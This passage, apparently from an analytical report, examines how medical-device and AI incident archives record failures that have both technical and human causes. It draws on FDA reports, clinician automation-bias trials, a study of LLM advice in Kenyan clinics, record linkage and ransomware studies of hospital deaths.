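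"Injury" describes what happened to the patient, while "analyst's mistake" describes why it happened. Regulators themselves say that user error can be a factor in a reportable event. If they stopped classifying such cases as injuries, the archive would hold even less information about harm in which people played a part. It would make more sense to keep the injury classification and add a separate field for the analyst's mistake.

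But many of the existing fields are empty. The location of the event was missing from all 943 reports, the date from 32%, and the reporter's occupation from 30%. For medical devices in general, the date was missing from 22% of reports and the occupation from 13%. Manufacturers can't always fill the gaps. The maker of the glucose monitor wrote in one report that the user had refused to help investigate the problem.

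Even a complete report about one patient may not reveal a fault. Suppose a device gives someone an 80% chance of having a disease, and she turns out to be healthy. The device may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the device is clearly wrong, but nobody could tell that from any one case. Babic and colleagues make this point about AI devices generally. The technical half of a joint failure may therefore be visible only in a large set of results, while the human half happens in a single consultation.

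A device that predicts diabetes might give its answer in log odds, a scale that few people can convert into a probability in their heads. Doctors could often misread the answer and misdiagnose patients even though the algorithm was working correctly, and no category in the database would fit this purely human error.

Other counts of reports on AI devices give quite different totals. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found 489 adverse events, all involving 36 of the devices. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) puts the number at 1,401 or more between 2021 and October 2025, for a longer list of 1,357 products. The periods and lists differ, and matching reports to devices is difficult because few reports include the device's approval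 number. So it isn't even clear how many reports about AI the archive contains.

It is even harder to tell how many of the reports are about the AI itself. At least 115 of the 1,401 mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. In the others, the AI may have played no part, or the person filing the report may not have known that it did. A surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place on a screen can't easily tell whether the cause was a sensor, the software or how the equipment was set up.

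Reuters also describes at least 16 reports that heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, that none of the events had harmed a patient, and that some were related to how data was displayed and not to the AI. The company didn't fully explain each incident, so the ones it attributed to user confusion may not be the ones it attributed to the display. But if a display confused its users, the same incident could be described either way, and the description would determine whether it counted against the user or the device.

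Studies of recalls have reached different conclusions about cause. Lin and colleagues attribute 75% of the recalls in their sample to software issues, while Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that deviations related to use were the most common trigger.

### Archives that allow several causes

Researchers who study public AI incidents have been more willing to give an event several causes. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional:

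- AI failures, in which the system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased results.
- Failures of human oversight, in which the people supervising a system don't notice its errors or don't overrule it.
- Integration harm, in which a system works as intended but causes damage because of where or how an organisation uses it.

One of her examples of failed oversight is plainly a joint failure. Some immigrants to the UK took a test run by the company ETS to show that they knew enough English. ETS used voice recognition software to look for people who had sat the test for somebody else. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas and began deporting people. If the software had been accurate or the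 reviewers more sceptical, far fewer innocent people would have been affected.

Each decision in that case could have looked normal, because a reviewer deals with one recording at a time and some applicants probably did cheat. But the total of 97% was absurd, and anyone who looked at it should have questioned it.

Hoffmann classifies a case from Arkansas as an AI failure. The state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should get. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, producing wrong results for more than 19% of these people. People kept complaining, but neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. An entry labeled only "AI failure" would omit the complaints that nobody had followed up.

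A search for faults is most likely to miss integration harm. In 2016 the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire with microphones. Over the next six years its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, roughly doubling such dispatches. According to the evaluation that Hoffmann cites, police then responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to make an arrest. This could have happened even if every alert had been correct. People who complained about waiting longer for the police would have had no reason to mention the microphones.

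Hoffmann checked her categories against a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, allowing more than one category per incident. AI failures contributed to 89 of the incidents. Allowing several categories is better than giving each event a single cause, but the brief gives totals only for individual mechanisms, not for combinations. As with the vendor's and the radiology department's totals, readers can't tell from these totals how many incidents involved both an AI failure and a failure of oversight.

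*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorts 499 publicly reported incidents by the harm, the underlying failure and the people affected, and reports which of these commonly occur together. Studies like this can find combinations if the original accounts mention both parts, but press reports often don't. Hoffmann warns that journalists favour striking stories, so the database probably contains too few cases of integration harm.

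### In defence of a single cause

Forms that record one cause per event have advantages. A busy nurse can pick one item from a list in a few seconds. The totals add up to 100%, so a manager can compare this year with last year without explaining why there are more causes than incidents. A report with one cause can also go straight to the team that has to deal with it, while a report with three may stall because three teams each expect the others to act.

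Consistency is harder to attribute to recording a single cause. Researchers often measure it with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the Swedish study, the two coders had very good scores of 0.86 for the causes in the staff's descriptions and 0.85 for those in the manufacturers' conclusions. Yet the causes they found differed between the two accounts in nearly half of the incidents. High agreement means that two people read a text the same way, but the text can still be wrong or leave out much of what happened.

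Recording only one cause per event can hide the events that had two. Suppose an archive holds 100 events, of which 40 had only a technical cause, 30 had only a human cause and 30 had both. A team that files the joint events under "human" will report 40 technical events and 60 human ones, while a team that files them under "technical" will report 70 and 30. Even if both teams applied their rules perfectly, they would give a hospital opposite advice about whether to spend money on software or staff. The dispute over Amazon's Kiro was this kind of disagreement about a single event.

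A form could avoid this by asking two yes-or-no questions: whether something went wrong with the technology, and whether something went wrong in the work around it. The answers would sort events into four groups (technical only, human only, both and neither). These also add up to 100%, which removes the best argument for recording a single cause, and reporters would have only one more box to tick. The form would also need a "don't know" option, because a radiologist who has never seen the vendor's error log can't honestly answer "no" to the first question.

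Extra boxes on a report form also have limits. The Swedish researchers could record two causes but did so for only one of 33 investigated incidents, because the accounts they read rarely gave two. The empty fields in MAUDE suggest that many people would leave new questions blank. Software such as the system described in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* might do some of the extra sorting, but only using what people have written down.

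Report forms may work better if they ask for less judgement and more description. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that reports on AI include the product's version, the state of the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response, and what the clinic did next. For the missed tumour, such a report would record that the model marked the scan clear, the radiologist approved it, and treatment began five months late. The radiologist wouldn't have to choose between blaming herself and blaming the software, and a researcher could later count the cases in which a user approved a wrong output. The proposal is untested, and these reports would take longer to fill in than a single box.

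Assigning each report a single cause is a reasonable way to decide who should deal with it first, but a poor way to explain why harm happens. A hospital with only single-cause records shouldn't use them to choose between better software and more staff.

### Reports without a number of uses

Even a perfect record of causes wouldn't show how often something goes wrong. Calculating that rate requires both the number of failures and the number of times people used the system, and these archives contain only reports of failures. Ten reports about a device would be worrying if doctors had used it 1,000 times, but might be a good sign if they had used it a million times.

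The TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before its maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 since, or about nine times as many per year. At least 10 people were injured, according to the reports, and two patients who had strokes are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

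If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation didn't change. If they used it about as often as before, the increase would be alarming, although news of the lawsuits might have encouraged more people to report. The archive can't show which of these happened. Integra is right that the reports don't prove the AI caused the injuries, but for the same reason they can't show it was harmless.

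Having few reports doesn't show that a device is safe either. Lin and colleagues found none for 655 of the 691 devices they studied. Some of those devices are probably safe, some may hardly ever be used, and others may have faults that nobody has noticed or reported. The two products with the most reports in the study by Babic and colleagues may rank highest only because their manufacturers are unusually diligent about reporting.

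An archive also cannot supply the pass-through rate, because that requires a count of the wrong outputs that people caught. Only 11 of the 266 events in the earlier analysis were near misses in which a user stepped in to prevent harm, compared with 43 in which harm occurred. The near-miss count is probably low because users seldom report the dangerous problems they catch. A doctor who spots a wrong dose on the screen is likely to correct it and carry on with her work.

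## What reviewers do when the machine is wrong

The easiest way to find out how many wrong outputs people catch is to plant errors. Jabbour and colleagues did this in a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians worked in 13 US states and viewed nine short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure. They had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

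The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without help. Advice from a reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Advice from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, a loss about four times as large as the gain.

About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a coloured overlay on the chest X-ray that marked the areas the model relied on most. The FDA had encouraged developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians could check it. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, and its overlay highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. This should have been a strong hint of a problem, but the explanations didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. When the model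 was sound, they helped a little, raising the accuracy gain from 2.9 to 4.4 points.

The experiment with 27 radiologists and fake AI suggestions, mentioned earlier, shows how much experience matters. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, less than half the rate of very experienced readers. When it was correct, the two groups did almost equally well. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first 10 suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. It warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because no real product was involved.

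### Wrong advice from language models

Language models might make automation bias worse, because their fluent answers can sound more certain than they should. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. But trials have shown that doctors follow wrong advice from these models too.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,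 compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

The course clearly didn't make the doctors immune. It may still have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Errors also get through when the doctor only has to approve a draft. Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports in a summary that 13 to 15 of the participants didn't deal with the errors adequately, and 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts went out unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

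### When doctor and model make the same mistake

Some of these lapses may not come from deference to the machine, because a doctor and a model can reach the same wrong answer independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two explanations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of the consultations.

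When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The 17-point difference suggests some deference, although it could be due to chance.

Deference can't explain any of the 38.8%. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, in which anyone could plausibly miss the diagnosis. The assistant also had only the information from the conversation, so if the doctor didn't ask about a symptom, both probably lacked the same fact. Training doctors to be more sceptical of AI would not reduce this kind of agreement, but a second opinion from someone who asked different questions might.

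The assistant was still useful overall. Doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up, which probably exaggerated the benefit, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Reminders, repeats and workload

None of these experiments reproduced the radiologist's evening of false alarms. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined alarm load in ordinary work, using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York. Their software showed reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000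 drug warnings a year. More than a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year.

Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit lowered the chance of acceptance by 30%, so two more would roughly halve it. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats lowered the chance by 10%. But clinicians who had more work because they saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

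For the radiologist, this suggests that the dozens of false alarms did more damage than the number of scans. But the evidence is indirect, because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages over whole years, which can't show what happens to one person at the end of a bad shift.

A low acceptance rate isn't necessarily a bad sign either, because clinicians are right to ignore many alerts. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, and the researchers couldn't check which ones mattered because the data contained more than a million alerts. But if at least 2% of the warnings were important, clinicians must have dismissed at least half of the important ones, unless they acted on some without clicking "accept".

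It isn't clear whether people also respond less to an alert the longer it has been around. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no decline. They cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research on colonoscopy in which doctors responded less to the software's prompts over a series of procedures.

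Research on nurses mostly agrees with the findings on the number of reminders. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

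### Approving an AI agent's requests

An AI agent that asks for permission before each action also produces a stream of prompts. Anthropic's 73% figure for human involvement in tool calls doesn't measure how many requests people approve, and even the approval rate wouldn't be a pass-through rate.

Suppose the agent in the hospital's booking office makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which would harm a patient, and the clerk approves 950. Her 50 refusals could include all 20 harmful requests or none, so her pass-through rate, the share of harmful requests she approves, could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If she approves 990, she approves at least 10 of the harmful ones. A very high approval rate is therefore worrying if the agent often proposes harmful actions, but reasonable if it almost never does.

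If clerks treat permission requests as the New York clinicians treated reminders, an agent that asks about every trivial step will get less attention when it asks about an important one. Reminders about vaccines are quite different from requests to cancel an appointment, so this is only a guess. The hospital could test it by inserting a few requests that a careful clerk should refuse, with the actions disabled.

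### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), the study of 16 Kenyan clinics mentioned at the start, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues could measure how many errors got through without having to plant them. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, had added a button to its patient records that sent the clinician's notes to a language model, GPT-4o, for advice. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't doctors. The records contained the original notes, the advice and the final notes, so the researchers could follow a recommendation from the model into the patient's file.

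A panel of doctors found 115 harmful recommendations in 1,469 encounters. Clinicians adopted 25 of them fully and 42 partly, and didn't act on the other 48. The pass-through rate was therefore 58% (67 of 115), with a margin of error of about nine points. The rate for full adoption alone was 22%. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

The same data show that multiplying two separate rates can be misleading. Clinicians changed their notes in response to the advice in 38% of all encounters. If they had adopted harmful advice at the same rate, about 43 of the 115 harmful recommendations would have reached the final notes. The actual number was 67, over 50% more.

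Omissions by the model explain part of that excess. The researchers re-examined the 37 cases that the panel had rated as major safety concerns and found that most were of this kind, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. In such a case the clinician made the mistake first and the model failed to catch it, so the wrong treatment could reach the final notes without the clinician changing a word. Both the clinician and the model had still failed, but a hospital that responded by telling clinicians to distrust the model would be addressing the wrong problem.

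Many of the major cases were also matters of judgement, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37. The 58% figure is the most direct measurement available from real clinics, but another panel might well have produced a different number.

Agweyu and colleagues contrast the 58% with the 22% of helpful advice that clinicians followed, and conclude that harmful advice was much more likely to be acted on. This comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians, because they had to correct their notes to benefit from helpful advice, whereas harmful advice that agreed with the notes required no action.

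In absolute numbers, ignoring good advice was the bigger problem. In 362 encounters, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan of their own although the model had given them helpful guidance, compared with 67 harmful recommendations that reached the final notes. A hospital that responded to those 67 by making its staff generally more suspicious of the software could easily do more harm than good.

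### What happened to the patients

The notes show what clinicians decided, but not what happened to their patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines patient outcomes in the later trial, which included 9,691 patients and also took place in Penda's clinics. The trial used a newer version of the tool, which checked the notes automatically and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Its instructions also reflected Kenyan treatment guidelines. The researchers gave 52 clinical officers access to the tool and compared their patients with those of 51 officers who worked without it.

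Within 14 days, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, but neither difference was statistically significant. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

This is good evidence against frequent serious harm, at least within two weeks, but much weaker evidence against rare harm. The trial found no related events among roughly 4,700 patients, which, by a standard statistical rule of thumb, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,600. Penda's clinics handled about 78,000 consultations in three months of 2024, so that rate could mean about 50 serious injuries over a similar period. There is no sign that this is happening, but the trial was too small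 to rule it out. The researchers say that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Fourteen days would also have been far too short to discover the missed tumour. The experts who decided whether a treatment had failed couldn't see the tool's advice. This was sensible, because knowing which patients' clinicians had used the tool might have biased their judgement. But it means the trial's main result can't show whether a particular failure began with a bad recommendation.

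In another review from the trial, experts assessed 1,000 outputs that came with a red signal. They rated 918 as safe and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, but considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 cases. Most of the unjustified responses therefore probably involved ignoring at least part of some good advice, as in the earlier study.

### Errors that people catch

Human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, leaving about one in eight. Whoever checks such a note often has a big advantage over the radiologist, because a clinician who was in the room remembers what the patient said, and a misheard word often makes no sense in context.

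In other settings, people don't use much of what the software produces. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted. An unused draft can't mislead a patient, but people who ignore most drafts discard good ones along with bad ones, and the unused drafts add to what they have to review.

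Some evidence also suggests that doctors don't copy AI output wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance. An automated classifier did little better than chance at telling them apart. This is reassuring, but the comparison covered all of the chatbot's output, most of which was presumably sound, so it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

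The results vary enormously between tasks:

| Task | Wrong output | Share that got past the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking speech-recognition notes | Clinically significant error | About 12% |
| Simulated consultations in Spain | Wrong diagnosis | 56% (39% when the doctor couldn't see it) |
| Kenyan clinics | Harmful recommendation | 58%, including partial adoption |
| Answering patients' messages | Error planted in a draft | 65–75% |
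| Rating mammograms | Wrong suggested category | 55% for very experienced readers, 80% for inexperienced ones |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. The mammogram figures, for example, include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, since they misjudged about a fifth of the images even when the suggestion was right. But differences in method probably don't explain a range as wide as 12 to 80%.

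Much of the variation probably depends on how hard the error is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. According to *For the record*, omissions are a particular problem because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The missed tumour was such an omission. A radiologist who reliably catches false alarms by checking the marked spot may be much worse at catching scans that the model has wrongly marked clear.

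Reviewers lapse more often when alerts are numerous or repetitive, and when an error is hard to detect. It is therefore unsafe to treat the model's errors and the reviewers' lapses as independent, and in most of these settings doing so would probably understate the harm. A hospital that knew its radiologists caught 90% of the model's false alarms would still have to measure separately how often they caught tumours the model had missed.

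Even that measurement could be too optimistic if it came from an experiment. The planted errors were far more common than one would hope to find in practice: 3 of 6 cases in Pakistan, 12 of 40 mammograms and 4 of 18 messages. Frequent errors give reviewers good reason to stay alert, but a reviewer who has approved 500 correct results in a row may have stopped looking. An experiment could also be too pessimistic, because its doctors have no colleagues to ask and no patients who come back a week later still feeling ill, both of which help catch mistakes in real clinics.

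## What appears when separate records are joined

The researchers in Kenya could follow a harmful recommendation into a patient's notes because Penda's software kept both in one file. More often, the two halves of a joint failure are recorded in different databases. Somebody then has to do record linkage, which means finding the entries in separate databases that concern the same person, device or event.

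Linking two databases starts with an identifier, a detail that both contain. In the example of the missed tumour, the vendor's log has the scan number and the patient's complaint has her name. They share no identifier, so the link has to go through a third record, the hospital's own file, which has both. The vendor's log also lists every alarm, so joining it to the rota would show how many alarms the radiologist had already dealt with that evening.

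The next step is to match the records. If both databases contain the same identifying number, software can look for exact matches. Otherwise, it can compare several weaker details and weigh each one. Two unrelated people have the same month of birth about 1 time in 12. If the month agrees in 95% of true matches, agreement multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by about 11 (0.95 ÷ (1/12)). Agreement on sex only doubles the odds. The software combines these figures and accepts pairs that score above a chosen threshold.

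Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A missed match leaves apart two records that belong together, often because of a typing error, while a false match joins records about different people or events. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 10,000 wrong outputs got a careless review. If clerks mistype 5% of the scan numbers in each database, the software will find about 1,800 of those 2,000. If it also attaches somebody else's careless review to 1% of the other 8,000 wrong outputs, it will add 80 joint failures that never happened, which is tolerable. But if only 100 wrong outputs had got a careless review, the same 1% would add 99 false cases, and about half of the joint failures on the list would be false. Someone therefore has to check the matches more carefully when the combination is rarer.

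### Incidents and injuries in the same admission

De Vos (2018), in *Healthcare improvement based on learning from adverse outcomes*, describes a study that joined three channels at a Dutch university hospital. It covers 26,383 surgical admissions from 2008 to 2014 and also appeared in the journal BMJ Quality & Safety. The channels had different authors and purposes:

- Staff, mostly nurses, reported incidents, meaning problems in the process of care, whether or not anyone was hurt.
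- Doctors recorded adverse events as a medical term with a severity score. The hospital's definition also covered harm from the illness itself, so it was wider than the usual one.
- Patients and their families wrote letters of complaint, which the complaints office kept in binders.

The adverse events were already linked to admissions. The researchers linked an incident report to an admission if the patient numbers were identical and the report was dated within the stay. Of 3,001 incident reports, 2,708 had the necessary details and 2,162 matched an admission. Most of the others had a mistyped patient number or concerned patients from other departments. Only 33 complaints matched, too few to draw many conclusions from.

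| Admissions | With an adverse event | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an incident | 730 | 869 | 1,599 |
| Without an incident | 4,108 | 20,676 | 24,784 |
| Total | 4,838 | 21,545 | 26,383 |

Without linkage, the hospital would have known only the total number of admissions with incidents and the total with adverse events, and the number with both could have been anything from 0 to 1,599. If incidents and adverse events were independent, about 293 admissions would have had both. There were 730, two and a half times as many.

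After adjustment for age, sex, surgery and general health, the odds of an adverse event were still three times as high in admissions with an incident. But the researchers didn't adjust for length of stay, which was typically 2 days for patients with neither problem and 19 days for patients with both. A longer stay leaves more time for both incidents and adverse events, and an adverse event can itself lengthen the stay, so the association doesn't show that the incidents caused the harm.

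A doctor judged whether the events in each pair were connected, and a nurse checked the plausible connections. They found a clinical connection in only 248 of the 730 admissions (34%). Among the 322 connected pairs, the incident came first in 56% and the adverse event came first in 44%. One patient bled after an overdose of heparin, which prevents clotting. Another bled first, and then something went wrong with the transfusion. Incident forms usually record whether a problem harmed the patient, but not whether harm led to the problem.

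Patients became delirious in 35.7% of the admissions with an accident, such as a fall or a pulled-out tube, compared with 1.6% of the others. When an accident was related to an adverse event, the adverse event usually came first. This order matters for prevention, because a manager who read only the accident reports might look for hazards on the ward when it could be more useful to watch confused patients closely.

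Linking records can also be reassuring when one source alone would look alarming. Reports of mistakes with drugs to prevent blood clots rose sharply during the study, but only 2 of the 97 patients affected had a clot during the same admission, and the overall rate of clots stayed the same. Some clots may have formed after the patients went home.

Each channel also contained information that belonged in another. Incident reports included 36 adverse events that doctors hadn't recorded, and staff had used 10 of the reports to pass on grievances that never became formal complaints.

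The study provides good evidence that linkage finds connections but little evidence about joint failures in particular, because it didn't separate technical faults from other incidents. It would also have missed the tumour, since it looked for harm only within the same admission.

### Ransomware and deaths in hospital

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation out of its computers until it pays the attackers. In a hospital, it can cut staff off from records and scans, and how much patients suffer depends partly on how well staff can manage without them. A death could therefore result from the combination of disabled computers and a poor emergency plan.

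American healthcare providers have to report breaches of patient data to the federal health department, which keeps a public register. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) compared the register with a list of 374 ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021. The researchers compiled the list from a security company's data, news reports and other sources, and matched it to the register by hand, using each organisation's name, its state and the date. The register lacked 84 of the attacks. Of the 290 it included, 203 were reported after the legal deadline of 60 days. Some of the missing attacks may not have belonged in the register, because it covers only breaches that affect at least 500 people, and organisations needn't report an attack if patient data probably wasn't exposed.

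Even a complete register couldn't have shown whether patients died. It records how many people had their data exposed, and at the time of the study it didn't include diverted ambulances or cancelled operations. An attack that stole a million records without interrupting care would look much worse on it than one that shut down a hospital's scanners and stole nothing. A neighbouring hospital that took in the diverted ambulances would have no breach to report.

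Medicare claims show whether a patient left hospital alive, but not whether the hospital's computers were working. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) joined their list of attacks to these claims using each hospital's identification number.

Neprash and colleagues studied patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, so the hospital couldn't have chosen them in response to it. The sickest people stay longest, so it would be unfair simply to compare these patients with those who had recently gone home. The researchers therefore made that comparison at attacked hospitals and at similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, then subtracted the second difference from the first. They estimated an increase of 1.27 percentage points in the share of patients who died in hospital, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. That is a 34% increase relative to the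 sample average of 3.74%. When they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the increase was 1.40 points, or 38%.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study *Hacked to Pieces?* puts the total at 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients, about one a month. An earlier working paper of the same name, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals. Together, these figures imply about one extra death per attack, and less than one for every two hospitals. No hospital could have noticed such a small increase in its own figures.

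There are good reasons to think that the attacks caused these deaths. None of the tested hospital characteristics, such as the number of admissions or the death rate, predicted when an attack would come. The working paper also found a larger increase, of 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks for which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. Attacked hospitals differed from the others, for example in being busier and having a slightly higher death rate. But the method removes differences that stay constant, and the second comparison uses only hospitals that were eventually attacked.

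The size of the effect is less certain. In the working paper, the first comparison gave an increase of only 0.77 points, which could have been due to chance. The published version used a more closely matched group of hospitals, which may explain part of the change.

McGlave and colleagues also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The definition of that count seems to include people who died before they could go home. If it does, some of the extra patients who died in hospital may otherwise have died soon afterwards somewhere else. Or the effect may have been too small to detect among the larger number of deaths over a longer period.

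The claims also don't show how anyone died. Revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week of an attack, so missing scans are a plausible cause, but a wrong dose copied from a paper chart would look the same in the data. Linking the records produced a figure for the deaths, but finding the reasons would still require reading the patients' files.

### The hospitals next door

In May 2021 ransomware disabled four hospitals in San Diego for about four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues examined two nearby emergency departments that were run by another organisation and whose computers worked normally throughout (*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, 2023).

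| At the two nearby departments | Four weeks before | During the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

These departments would have seen only a bad month in their own records. The cause was in another organisation's computers, and only the place and the dates linked the two.

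Visits were still high after the attack, so something else, such as the season, may have been raising them. If visits would have risen steadily from 218 to 239 a day without the attack, about 229 would have been normal for the attack month, and the attack would explain about 22 of the 33 extra daily visits. The increase in ambulance arrivals is more convincing because most of it disappeared once the attacked hospitals had recovered.

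It isn't clear how much the crowding hurt patients. People with suspected strokes got brain scans as quickly as before. Nationally, Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. But Straw and colleagues cite a study of cardiac arrests near an attacked hospital, in which the share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The small number of cases could explain much of that drop. Still, an average over all patients could hide serious harm to the few who need treatment within minutes.

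WannaCry, a ransomware attack in May 2017, infected 34 of the trusts that run National Health Service services in England. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared national hospital data for infected and uninfected trusts. In the week of the attack, infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients and cancelled roughly 13,500 appointments, but deaths in their emergency departments didn't change. The official inquiry had also found no reports of harm to patients.

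This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A researcher stopped the spread of WannaCry on the first day. The study counted deaths only in emergency departments, not on the wards where the American patients died. The study's margin of error allows for up to 0.1 extra deaths per trust per day, which would add up to about 20 over the week.

The lack of reports is even weaker evidence, because an attack can also disable a hospital's reporting system. Straw and colleagues also found social media posts by staff who said they had been discouraged from reporting problems during an attack and feared for their jobs. Reports may therefore be scarcest when harm is most likely. Claims are more dependable in this respect, because a hospital has a strong reason to send its bills once its computers work again.

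### American reports and European notices about AI devices

For AI devices, Ren and colleagues combined the FDA's MAUDE database with a collection of field safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers publish these notices when they correct a problem with a product, which may be anything from a misprinted label to a faulty algorithm.

The two channels had no common device number, so the researchers searched by manufacturer and product name. This produced 909 matches among the notices. They removed 223 that weren't about the device itself, such as those about an accessory, and then the duplicates, which left 179. They then checked which of 903 AI devices authorised in the United States had been recalled there by August 2024.

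| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| American reports only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
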